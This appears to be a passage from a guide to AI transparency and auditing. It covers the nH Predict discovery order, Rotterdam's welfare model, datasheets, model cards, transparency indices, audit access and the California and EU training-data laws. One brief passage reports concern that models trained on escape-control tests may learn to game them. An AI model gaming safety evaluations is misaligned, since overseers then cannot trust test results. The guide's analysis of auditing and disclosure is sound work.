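On 9 March 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce many of the records that an investigator would want at each stage:

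- policies and training materials for skilled nursing care from 2017 onwards, so that the plaintiffs can compare practice before and after the company adopted nH Predict
- performance, pay and disciplinary records for care coordinators and medical directors
- documents on the purpose of nH Predict, including whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions
- the papers of the company's AI Review Board concerning nH Predict
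- the names of the staff who took part in denying care to 300 patients

She did not require UnitedHealth to produce the software's data, rules or source code, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. A court doesn't need to know how the model calculates a length of stay to decide whether doctors made the decisions. If the plaintiffs had claimed that the model itself discriminated against some patients, its data and code would have mattered much more.

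In the order, the judge left for later in the case the question of whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company received an extension and had by then produced over 60,000 pages. The documents go to the plaintiffs, so the public may see only what the lawyers later file in court. According to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the two sides were still disputing in August which defences UnitedHealth could raise.

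### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Reporters can sometimes obtain both a model and records of its use. In 2023, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an investigation of a model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam had used until 2021 to help choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The reporters obtained the model, its code and its training data, partly through freedom-of-information requests.

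With the model, the reporters could score invented people, varying one characteristic at a time to see how the score changed. Being a woman or speaking little Dutch raised the score. The training data, which came from 12,707 past investigations, gave the reporters realistic combinations of characteristics to test and showed them whose cases the model had learned from. Interviews with welfare recipients showed what an investigation could mean for them.

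Reporters could have run the tests on invented people with the model file alone. But with only that file, they would not have known how common each characteristic was among real recipients, so they could not have estimated which groups the city would investigate most. They also would not have known that a high score led to an investigation rather than, say, an offer of help with paperwork.

### Social structure as part of the explanation

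Smart and Kasirzadeh argue that social structures, such as institutional rules, routines and the distribution of resources, can partly explain a model's outputs. Such a socio-structural explanation can combine facts about the institution with an account of the model.

The philosopher Alan Garfinkel gives the example of a teacher who decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary, who writes an original and thoughtful exam, gets the A because hers is the best exam in a class where the teacher allowed only one. The quality of her exam does not fully explain her grade, because if another student had written an equally thoughtful one, the teacher would still have given only one A.

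Smart and Kasirzadeh's toy example is a hiring model that keeps recommending men for senior posts. A SHAP explanation shows that one man's ten years of leadership experience added 0.4 to his score, while a woman's seven years added 0.2. Auditors then discover that 85% of the executives in the training data were men, and that the model subtracts 0.1 per year for career gaps longer than six months. Of the female candidates, 40% have gaps, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10% of the men, whose gaps average one year. If every gap counts in full, the average penalty is 0.4 × 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.10 for women and 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for men. Smart and Kasirzadeh attribute the difference in gaps to the expectation that women will do most of the childcare.

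nH Predict may need a similar explanation. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of the health algorithm that predicted costs, told STAT that "length of stay is not some biological variable", in a remark that Futurism quotes. Some patients leave a nursing home because they cannot pay or have poor insurance. A prediction based on their stays would partly reflect when the money ran out, even if every calculation in the model were correct.

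A candidate's record and the model's parameters determine her score, and a two-year gap lowers it by 0.2 whatever the reason for the gap. A sceptic could therefore object that all this explains society and not the model. The objection holds for why one woman scored lower than one man. But why women score lower on average also depends on how many women have career gaps, and the parameters do not contain that number. If the company used the same model in a country where men and women took equal leave, this part of the difference would disappear without any change to the model.

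People can read a rule in full and still miss whom it disadvantages. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a hand-written rule that refuses benefits to people who have been unemployed for more than six months. The rule may disadvantage women on maternity leave, but a reader has to know who takes such leave to see the problem.

Statistics about the candidates are enough to calculate the difference in scores. But the reasons behind those statistics, such as expectations about childcare, matter to someone who wants to know whether the difference will last or what could reduce it.

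But those reasons have causes of their own. Women's career gaps may depend on the cost of childcare, which depends on public spending, and the chain has no natural end. Explanations of a model's internals have the same problem, since a neuron's behaviour has causes in the training data, which has causes too. In both cases, people can stop once they have answered the question they asked. An employer who wants a fairer model can stop at its penalty for career gaps, while a legislator may need to trace the gaps back to parental leave.

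An employer could abuse this reply by blaming "society" for a penalty that it could remove immediately. An investigator can guard against this by stating which outputs would change, and by how much, if each social fact she cites were different. In the toy example, equal career gaps would remove 0.09 of the average difference in scores. Smart and Kasirzadeh also cite decades of excluding women from leadership, but measuring the effect of that would require training the model on a different hiring history and comparing the results.

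## Writing a disclosure that supplies the missing facts

The investigator has spent months reconstructing facts that people at the bank already knew. One person chose late payment as the target, another wrote the rule about the manager's signature, and each could have explained their decision in a paragraph. A disclosure is a statement of such facts by the people who know them. If the bank writes a good one, the next investigator can start with the facts that this one had to reconstruct.

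### Working back from a question

The bank could simply publish whatever records it has. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, recommend starting instead from who needs the information and what they will decide with it. Their example is Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Reports, which describe real cases of misuse in enough detail for governments, security teams and other developers to recognise similar ones. (Both writers have ties to Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on disclosure.)

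For each question, the bank needs to identify the fact that answers it, who knows that fact, which document should include it and who should see it.

| Group | Reader's question | Fact that answers it | Who holds it | Document | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | What does my credit score predict? | The event, and why the bank chose it | Credit model's developers | Model card | Everyone |
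| Design | Does the chatbot's training favour flattery? | Reward signals, their weights and the text they covered | Language model's developer | System card | Everyone; exact weights to auditors |
| Data | Are people like me in the data? | Sources, dates, filters and missing groups | Data team | Datasheet | Everyone; sample records to auditors |
| Data | Did another model write the training text? | Lineage | Data team | Datasheet and model card | Everyone |
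| Deployment | Which version answered me on 10 June? | Dated changes to the model, prompt and filters | Chatbot's operator | Change log | Customers |
| Deployment | Does the chatbot have instructions to sell me a loan? | System prompt | Chatbot's operator | System card | Everyone, apart from rules that would help attackers |
| Use | Can a person overrule my refusal? | The signature rule and the number of overrides | Lending department | Refusal letter and yearly report | Applicants and the regulator |
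| Use | How many refusals are wrong? | Results of a review of randomly chosen refusals | Compliance department | Yearly report | Everyone |

The people who hold these facts often work for different organisations. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) describes HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses build AI agents that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of these agents, and the businesses that build them cannot inspect the model. If the bank had built its chatbot this way, nobody on its staff could explain how OpenAI had rewarded the model during training.

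The bank should then write that it does not know and name the company that does. If it leaves the entry empty, the reader cannot tell whether the bank has no filter, does not know whether it has one or will not describe it. In their survey, Staufer and colleagues use separate labels for confirmed absence, information they could not find and questions that do not apply. A company writing about itself also needs to label the facts it is withholding and give the reason.

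### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Three kinds of document have become common, and each covers part of the table.

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) borrowed the datasheet from the electronics industry, where even the simplest component comes with a description of its characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their questions follow the stages of a dataset's life, from motivation, composition and collection to preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. For example, they ask who paid for the dataset, whether it is a representative sample and, if not, why not, whether the people in it consented, and whether the creators kept the raw data. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

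They did not intend datasheets to track versions or provenance, or to prove what a dataset contains. A datasheet also cannot describe what a later developer does with the data, such as using only half of it or training a model to predict something the dataset's creators never considered.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A model card has nine sections, which cover the model, its intended use, factors that might affect its performance, performance measures, test data, training data, test results, any ethical concerns, and further warnings and advice. The main innovation was reporting results separately for different groups of people, so that a good average could not hide poor performance for some groups. A later review, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, mentions a concern that such cards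 suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

A model card covers one model, but the bank's customers use a system that also contains prompts, filters and retrieved documents. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises from the interaction of data, model and product. The leading laboratories use their system cards mainly to report safety tests. Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google concentrate on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. Few of the tests involve the finished product. Of 30 agents, only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a card about the agent itself and not just its underlying model.

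| Document | Structural facts it supplies | Structural facts it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Purpose, sources, collection, cleaning and consent | Rejected alternatives, and which models used the data and how |
| Model card | Intended use, test data and results by group | Why the developers chose the target, and everything around the model |
| System card | The product's components, safety tests and safeguards | Details of the training data and rewards, and what customers do with the output |

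The largest gap is in information about use. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reviews existing templates and sorts them into data, model, system and usage levels, so some already cover use. But the developer who writes a system card rarely knows a bank's rule about signatures, and the bank's lending department may never have heard of system cards.

### Contents without reasons

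Even a complete list of sources may leave out what a critic most needs. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) starts from the summaries that developers have published under new laws. OpenAI's summary, for instance, lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, but copyright holders cannot tell from it whether their work is in the data.

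Orr argues that more detail of the same kind would not be enough, because readers can know what is in a dataset and still know little about why it is there. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run crawlers, programs that collect web pages, and outsiders do not know how these crawlers find pages or in what order they collect them. Research on other crawlers has found that such design choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Listing "web pages" as a source does not reveal these choices, and neither would listing every address, unless the reader also knew which pages the crawler had passed over.

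His second argument is that dataset creators improvise, then document their work as a clean series of steps. Readers cannot see that anyone considered another option, so they have no reason to think the decision could have gone differently and nothing to contest.

Some of the evidence that creators improvise comes from *The social construction of datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024), a study based on interviews with 18 people who had made influential datasets. One had wanted equal numbers of men and women in videos of people assembling IKEA furniture. The team was short of time and money and "didn't want to throw out data that we'd already collected", so the dataset has too many men. A creator of C4, a large collection of web text, said the team had looked for the fastest way to satisfy its constraints. Creators of very large datasets rarely looked at the data and sometimes felt unable to check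 it.

Most of the 18 interviewees worked at universities and non-profit organisations, and employees of private companies were generally reluctant to take part. The interviews therefore show how people built many well-known public datasets, but they are weaker evidence about today's commercial laboratories, which have more money and their own deadlines.

Orr's criticism fits common practice better than it fits the original proposal. Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to read every question before collecting any data and to answer each one at the relevant stage, so that the questions could still change what they did. They opposed automating the work for the same reason. But the two sample datasheets in their paper describe well-known existing datasets, chosen largely because good documentation made the answers easy to find. Many people who copied the format would have learned it from examples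 written after the data had been collected.

A disclosure that explains why data was chosen still needs to list what the data contains. An author who wants to know whether a company copied her book needs the list and may not care why the company chose the book. Nobody can check a stated reason without the contents, either. If a developer says it left out a website because of its poor quality, a sceptic will want to read some of the pages.

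### A record of reasons

To preserve the reasons, developers have to write them down as they decide. This is what the bank's entry about its target might have contained:

- **Date and decision:** 12 January 2025. Train the model to predict payments thirty days late.
- **Alternatives:** Loans never repaid; money lost on each loan.
- **Reason:** Only 3% of past loans were never repaid, and it takes two years to find out. Late payments are five times as common and appear within months.
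- **Decided by:** Head of credit risk.
- **Not checked:** Whether borrowers who pay late cost the bank money.
- **Reconsider:** January 2027, when the latest loans will be two years old.

The "Not checked" line is the most valuable to an outsider because it shows her where to look first. Someone writing a tidy account two years later would probably leave it out.

Datasheets should also cover small decisions about cleaning data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of missing values. If a team fills the gaps with the most common value, it should explain in the datasheet why it chose that value, why it did not delete the incomplete records and what the filled-in entries mean. Otherwise, the next user has to infer all this from the data. If 30% of applicants left "income" blank and the bank entered the most common figure for all of them, a later analyst might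 conclude that an unusually large share of applicants earn exactly the same amount.

Data Analysis Decision Records (DADR) is a simple file format for entries like these. People draft a decision, accept or reject it, and later replace it without deleting the old one. The format's designers also suggest having a language model read existing code and identify the key decisions. This saves time, but code seldom contains the reasons for them. The bank's code could show that it predicts whether payments will be thirty days late, and perhaps that nobody wrote a version for unpaid loans, but not that the head of credit risk thought two years was too long to wait.

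Recording sixty decisions at twenty minutes each takes 20 hours, which is little for a project that lasts months. Legal risk is a greater deterrent. In the nH Predict case, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the software's purpose, and a candid entry can help the other side. Copyright lawsuits give AI developers a similar reason to write down as little as possible about their data. Staff who expect a hostile lawyer to read their notes may also record safer reasons than the real ones.

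A company can reduce these drawbacks by showing the full record only to an auditor and publishing a summary. To prove that it did not write an entry later, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry on the day it makes the decision. An auditor who suspects that entries were written later should check whether every decision has one good reason, no rejected alternative and no mention of money or deadlines.

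### Rewriting a vague entry

Suppose the datasheet for the bank's chatbot describes part of the training text as "publicly available web data, filtered for quality". Most readers would find nothing wrong with this sentence, and it answers none of their questions. The data team could replace it with these entries:

| Item | Rewritten entry |
|---|---|
| Source | 2,000,000 English-language pages from 400 websites about personal finance, including 12 public forums. The list of sites is attached. |
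| Dates | Collected 3–28 February 2026. Most pages date from before 2020. |
| Filter rule | First, remove pages under 200 words. Then remove pages that score below 0.5 on a classifier trained to recognise text like the bank's brochures. |
| Share removed | The length rule removed 800,000 pages (40%). The classifier removed 720,000 of the remaining 1,200,000 (60%). In total, the rules removed 76%. |
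| Reason | Short pages were mostly menus. The team used brochures as examples of good writing because it already had them, and the launch date left no time to label other pages. |
| Known gaps | Forum posts fell from 600,000 pages (30% of the total) to 24,000 (5%). The team did not check which subjects this affected. |

A reader can now see that "quality" meant resembling a bank brochure. The two rules removed 96% of the forum posts but only about 67% of the other pages. Forum posts are more likely than brochures to include accounts from people who have fallen behind on their loans, so the chatbot may handle these people's questions badly. A compliance officer who read this entry would know to test the chatbot on messages from customers in debt.

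The total share removed would not have revealed the problem, since the same 76% could have been removed evenly across every kind of page. The data team should count what each rule removed from each important group. This is easy while the raw data still exist but may be impossible a year later.

Precise entries can still be false, but they are easier to check than vague ones such as "filtered for quality", which no sample could contradict. According to the entry, the rules removed 1,520,000 pages, of which 576,000 (38%) were forum posts. An auditor who reads 200 of the removed pages, chosen at random, should find about 76 forum posts. If she finds only 20, the entry is wrong.

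### Measurements of what developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed measurement of disclosure. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses the size of its training data. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

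The average final score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and Midjourney and xAI scored 14. Some of the indicators correspond to structural facts:

| Group | What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The stages of training and the objective of each | About half of the companies disclosed them |
| Data | Five items: size, languages, subject areas, outside access and replicability | Average score 15% |
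| Data | How the company acquired the data | Average score 31% |
| Deployment | A log of changes to the model | All 13 companies published one |
| Use | How much people use the model, and for what | Average score 25% |
| Use | Who uses it and in which products | Average score 29% |

Most of the companies scored below even the 15% average for data. Eight received no points, while IBM received every available point. Without IBM, the average falls to about 8%.

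The average for all indicators was 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues describe the change as a decline. But the comparison is weak because they replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. Only half as many companies submitted reports as the year before. Some reversals are still clear. For example, in 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

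IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but OpenAI might lose more by doing the same. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand such information, and it puts the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, so competitors have less to gain from copying it. Wan and colleagues also cite copyright litigation as a reason for secrecy about data, but they see each company's own priorities as the main explanation because the companies differed so much.

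Publishing a model's parameters does not supply the missing facts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the description of the data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Full release is possible, however, and Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's parameters, data and training code.

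Developers of agents, a newer kind of product, disclose even less about safety. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 items of information about each of 30 agents available at the end of 2025. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or 17%. For the eight items on safety, evaluation and social impact, they found nothing for 135 of 240 entries, or 56%. For 25 of the agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and did not test the agents, so some of these developers may have run tests without publishing the results. All the companies had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four sent substantial comments.

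Thousands of smaller developers share models on the website Hugging Face. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports that only 42.8% of 74,970 models there had a model card, but those with a card accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) found that popular datasets were also more fully documented. Of the hundred most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads.

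Such counts measure whether a section contains text, so "publicly available web data, filtered for quality" would count as a completed section. They also show what developers like to write about. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) analyzed 100 model cards and found that over 90% described the model's architecture, while roughly 60% mentioned unsuitable uses.

### Effects on readers

Better documents help only if people read them and judge systems differently as a result. In a 2021 experiment, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while they used it to solve a problem. Eleven also received a datasheet, which they opened, and they raised ethical concerns earlier and more often than the others. The groups were small, and engineers in a study may read more carefully than engineers with a deadline, but the result is fairly direct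 evidence that a datasheet can lead people to notice a flaw.

Ordinary users also react to information about data, though not always in ways that protect them. Chen and Sundar (2023) tested a prototype image classifier on 430 people. Those who saw that its training images had accurate labels found the data more credible and therefore trusted the system more. But the effect disappeared when the system's results showed racial bias. These users relied on the description of the data only when they could not see how the system performed. A misleading description could therefore do the most harm where users have no results to compare it with, as when a bank refuses an applicant who never learns how it treated the others.

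Download counts are weaker evidence. *What's documented in AI?* reports that weekly downloads rose moderately after detailed cards were added to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. This suggests that developers value documentation, but not that it helped them choose more suitable models, since a long card might simply make a model look more professional.

### Tested reliability as a substitute

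A sceptic could say that nobody needs all these facts if the system works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they knew it worked. In 2018, Durán and Formanek developed this idea for computer models and called it computational reliabilism. They argue that people can be justified in trusting an output that nobody can trace step by step, as long as the process behind it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from formal checks of the software, comparison with real outcomes, tests under varied conditions, past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

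This is a good argument against demanding a full account of a model's internals. It is a much weaker argument against demanding structural facts, because several of them are part of the evidence of reliability. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs reliably, and a hospital that knew only this would have kept using it to find ill patients. A reader can't apply a reliability figure without knowing what the developers measured, on which people and with which version of the system.

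She also needs to know whether the test was fair. Suppose a model answers 850 of 1,000 test questions correctly, but 300 of the questions were in its training data and it got 297 of those right. Its score was 85% overall but only 553 / 700 = 79% on the new questions. A rival that scored 82% without having seen any of the questions may well be the better model. None of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues examined adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

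The same difficulty affects tests of whether AI systems would try to escape human control. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on such tests, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Finding out would require facts about the training.

Evidence of reliability can replace some disclosure when independent testers use new cases, measure what the system is meant to achieve and test the version in use. A hospital with such results for its own patients could manage without a datasheet for the knee model. The results would still not show whether a patient's X-rays had been used without her consent, since a reliable system can be built on data used without permission.

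### Disclosure and the power to act

Ananny and Crawford raised a different objection in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), arguing that seeing inside a system does not give people the power to change it. If a company discloses a harmful practice and nothing happens, the public may become cynical instead of better protected. Transparency also leaves individuals to find the information, understand it and act on it. A company can bury an important fact among thousands of trivial ones.

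Even if the bank's applicant learns that the model predicts late payments and not losses, she cannot retrain it, and every other lender in town may use a similar one.

But others can sometimes act on information when she cannot. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care, and that statement allowed the patients' contract claims to continue. A disclosure can create an obligation as well as supply information. The maker of the health algorithm worked on a new target after researchers showed the effects of the old one. In both cases, the facts reached people with some leverage, because the lawyers had a contract and the company could reproduce the researchers' findings on its own data.

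Ananny and Crawford also recommended examining the whole system, including its people and institutions, not only the software. Disclosing structural facts follows that advice but does not answer their point about power. To answer it, the bank has to offer a remedy along with the fact. In a refusal letter, the bank could state that a manager can overrule the score, name the manager, give the deadline for requesting an override and report how many of last year's requests succeeded. If the bank reports that 12 out of 1,000 applicants obtained an override, the regulator has a reason to ask about the other 988.

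## Obtaining facts that developers and operators withhold

The bank may refuse to tell anyone about the other 988. An investigator's options then depend largely on her role, because a business customer, an auditor, a refused applicant and a regulator have very different powers. The table starts with routes that need the company's agreement and ends with those that can override its refusal.

| Route | Who can use it | Structural facts it reaches | What it has produced |
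|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A buyer, before signing | Whatever the seller agrees to supply | Little that the public can see |
| Auditor access | An auditor the company lets in | Any of the four groups, depending on the terms | Mostly tests of what models output |
| Statutory publication | Everyone | Mainly the training data, in outline | Lists of broad types of source |
| Individual's right to information | The person a decision affects | How the system used her data, and sometimes its role in the decision | A 2025 ruling that a formula is not an explanation |
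| Official inquiry | A regulator or legislature | Documents, code and the model itself | Insurers' denial rates, from a Senate inquiry |
| Court disclosure | A party to a lawsuit | Anything relevant to the claim | UnitedHealth's internal papers on nH Predict |

The stronger routes tend to be slow. The nH Predict patients sued in November 2023 and waited 28 months for the order to produce documents. An investigator should therefore start with the mildest route that can get her the fact she needs. She should also keep a dated copy of every refusal, since a regulator or judge will want to know exactly what she asked for.

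### Contract

A hospital buying software, or a bank licensing a language model, has the most influence before it signs. Cofone suggests that the buyer first ask what the system optimises and whether that is what the buyer wants, then ask about error rates for each affected group, how the seller assembled the training data, and how it tested the system and will monitor it. The buyer doesn't need to understand the model's mathematics to do this. Cofone treats a seller's lack of performance data as a warning sign.

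If a supplier promises only "reasonable information on request", it can decide what is reasonable. The bank would do better to specify the facts, the deadline and the penalty in the contract. For example, the supplier could agree to list the reward signals for each version of the model and to announce any change ten working days ahead, or lose 10% of that month's fee for each late notice. The supplier should also have to obtain the same facts from its own suppliers, since it may not know how another company trained the underlying model.

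Small buyers can seldom negotiate such terms with a leading AI company, and the bank's applicants are not parties to the contract. Outsiders also have trouble judging how well this route works. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that developers who give assessors access to non-public information usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Governments have more bargaining power than most buyers because they buy on a large scale, and Brundage and colleagues want them to make audits a condition of purchase.

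### Degrees of auditor access

An auditor's findings depend on what the company lets her examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access.

| Access | What an auditor could do at the bank |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send in invented applications and read the scores |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probabilities behind the chatbot's words |
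| White-box | Read all the parameters and activations, switch components off and fine-tune the model |
| Outside-the-box | Read the training data, code, design documents, deployment records and internal test results |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so her results depend on which ones she thinks of. She cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows her test cases can also correct the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

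White-box access solves some of these problems but provides few structural facts. According to Casper and colleagues, it allows stronger attacks, interpretability research and fine-tuning, but any evaluation of the developer's data or methods requires outside-the-box access. Access to documents and data therefore matters more for obtaining structural facts than access to the model's internals.

However, "outside-the-box" access can range from a short model card to a company's complete training records. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to state what access they had, because readers need to know this to interpret an audit.

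*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. Querying exposes no code or data, costs relatively little, and works the same way after the developer replaces the model. It also produces evidence that can be clearly attributed to the system. If the bank's model gives two applicants different scores when only their postcodes differ, the postcode affected the score. A suspicious pattern in the training data is less conclusive, because the model may never have learned it.

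Cen and Alur accept that querying cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They differ from Casper and colleagues mainly over how often auditors need more than queries. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, because auditors cannot design a new procedure for every system. That seems reasonable for a yearly check of whether a model treats two groups alike, but such a check would not help someone who wants to know why the bank chose late payments as its target.

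They also propose treating an audit as a statistical test, in which the starting assumption serves as a legal presumption. Suppose the bank tells its regulator that managers overrule at least 5% of the model's refusals. An auditor with outside-the-box access draws 300 refusals at random and finds 4 overrides. If the bank's figure were right, she would expect at least 15, and the chance of finding 4 or fewer would be below 0.1%. She can therefore reject the bank's claim, which she could not have done by querying the model, however many queries she ran.

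The presumption matters most when the company controls how much evidence the auditor gets. If the bank released only 20 files and none contained an override, the auditor could not reject its claim, because a sample with no overrides would occur about 36% of the time at a true rate of 5%. A regulator can avoid rewarding the bank for releasing so few files by putting the burden of proof on the bank, which would then have to supply enough files to show that the rate is 5%.

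Brundage and colleagues give a more recent list of what auditors of the leading AI developers should see. It includes model internals, training processes, computing power allocation, governance records and staff interviews. Access to the most sensitive material could be limited to a few members of the audit team, working on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

They also define four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Several of the writers work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain from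 more demand for audits. Their proposal concerns safety and security, so an author might not learn from such an audit whether a company trained on her book.

Developers have so far kept considerable control over outside audits. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that some developers had voluntarily let auditors in, but that none was publicly known to have given them more than black-box access and limited documents such as model cards. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can still strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A company that pays its auditor can also hire a more lenient one next time. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that the industry look for other ways to pay for audits.

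### California's training data law

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, a commentary with links to the court papers, describes its twelve topics, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Topics the summary must cover |
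|---|---|
| Origin | Sources or owners of the datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them; whether they contain material protected by intellectual property rights |
| Contents | Number of data points; types of data; personal information; aggregate consumer information; synthetic data |
| Handling | Cleaning or processing, and its purpose; collection period; date of first use |
| Purpose | How the data serve the system's intended purpose |

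The law covers free products and releases going back to 2022, and it has no exemption for small companies. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026) point out in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* that it also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model. If the bank offered its chatbot to Californians, it would have to describe the data it used for fine-tuning. The law would not apply to the bank's credit model, because that model is not generative.

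The first summaries contain little detail. OpenAI's summary lists one set of broad sources for all its systems, so readers cannot tell which model used which source. It gives the start of collection as around 2018. xAI's summary also lists only broad groups, such as public internet data. Orr compares such statements to "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

Collection dates can sometimes still help. If a summary shows that collection ended in June 2025, an illustrator who first shared a drawing that September can rule out that dataset, but she learns almost nothing if collection is continuing. AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works, so even a much better summary might not let her find out whether a dataset includes her drawing.

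xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, which would violate the First Amendment, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. It also calls the law too vague.

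California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product. In MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Bonta describes them as "classic commercial speech", which American courts let states regulate more freely than political speech. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, has supported California in the appeal, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that a group of AI researchers has also supported California, warning that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and overlap with the tests used to measure a model.

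On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins. Developers must keep publishing the summaries in the meantime.

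California's defence of AB 2013 may limit what the law can achieve. The state's lawyers say that it asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. If the judges uphold the law for that reason, developers can cite the ruling when asked for more detail. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own, so Popular AI expects enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law.

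### The European training summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, is more specific than California's list. For web data, companies list the names of the crawlers, the collection period and the top 10% of internet domains, ranked by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

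Suppose a large developer collected text from 2 million domains and has to name the top 200,000. An author whose site ranks 150,000th can find it on the list and learn that the developer copied something from it, but not which pages. A site that ranks 300,000th is not on the list even though the developer copied from it too, so a domain's absence is not evidence that the developer copied nothing from it.

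The bank would probably not have to publish a European summary for its chatbot. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Orr considers early compliance with both the Californian and European laws broad and vague, but his detailed example is OpenAI's Californian summary, so his criticism is better supported for California.

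### A person's right to an explanation

People affected by an automated decision in the EU can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and an Austrian court later found that it had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that judgment, declined to act.

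On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that a company that had automatically assessed a woman's creditworthiness must explain to her the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and in terms she can understand, so a complex formula or a description of every computing step is not enough. The judges suggested the company could tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

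That suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, from which the bank's applicant would not learn what event the score predicts or whose records trained the model. She could argue that the predicted event is one of the "principles" the bank applied, but the judgment does not settle whether it is.

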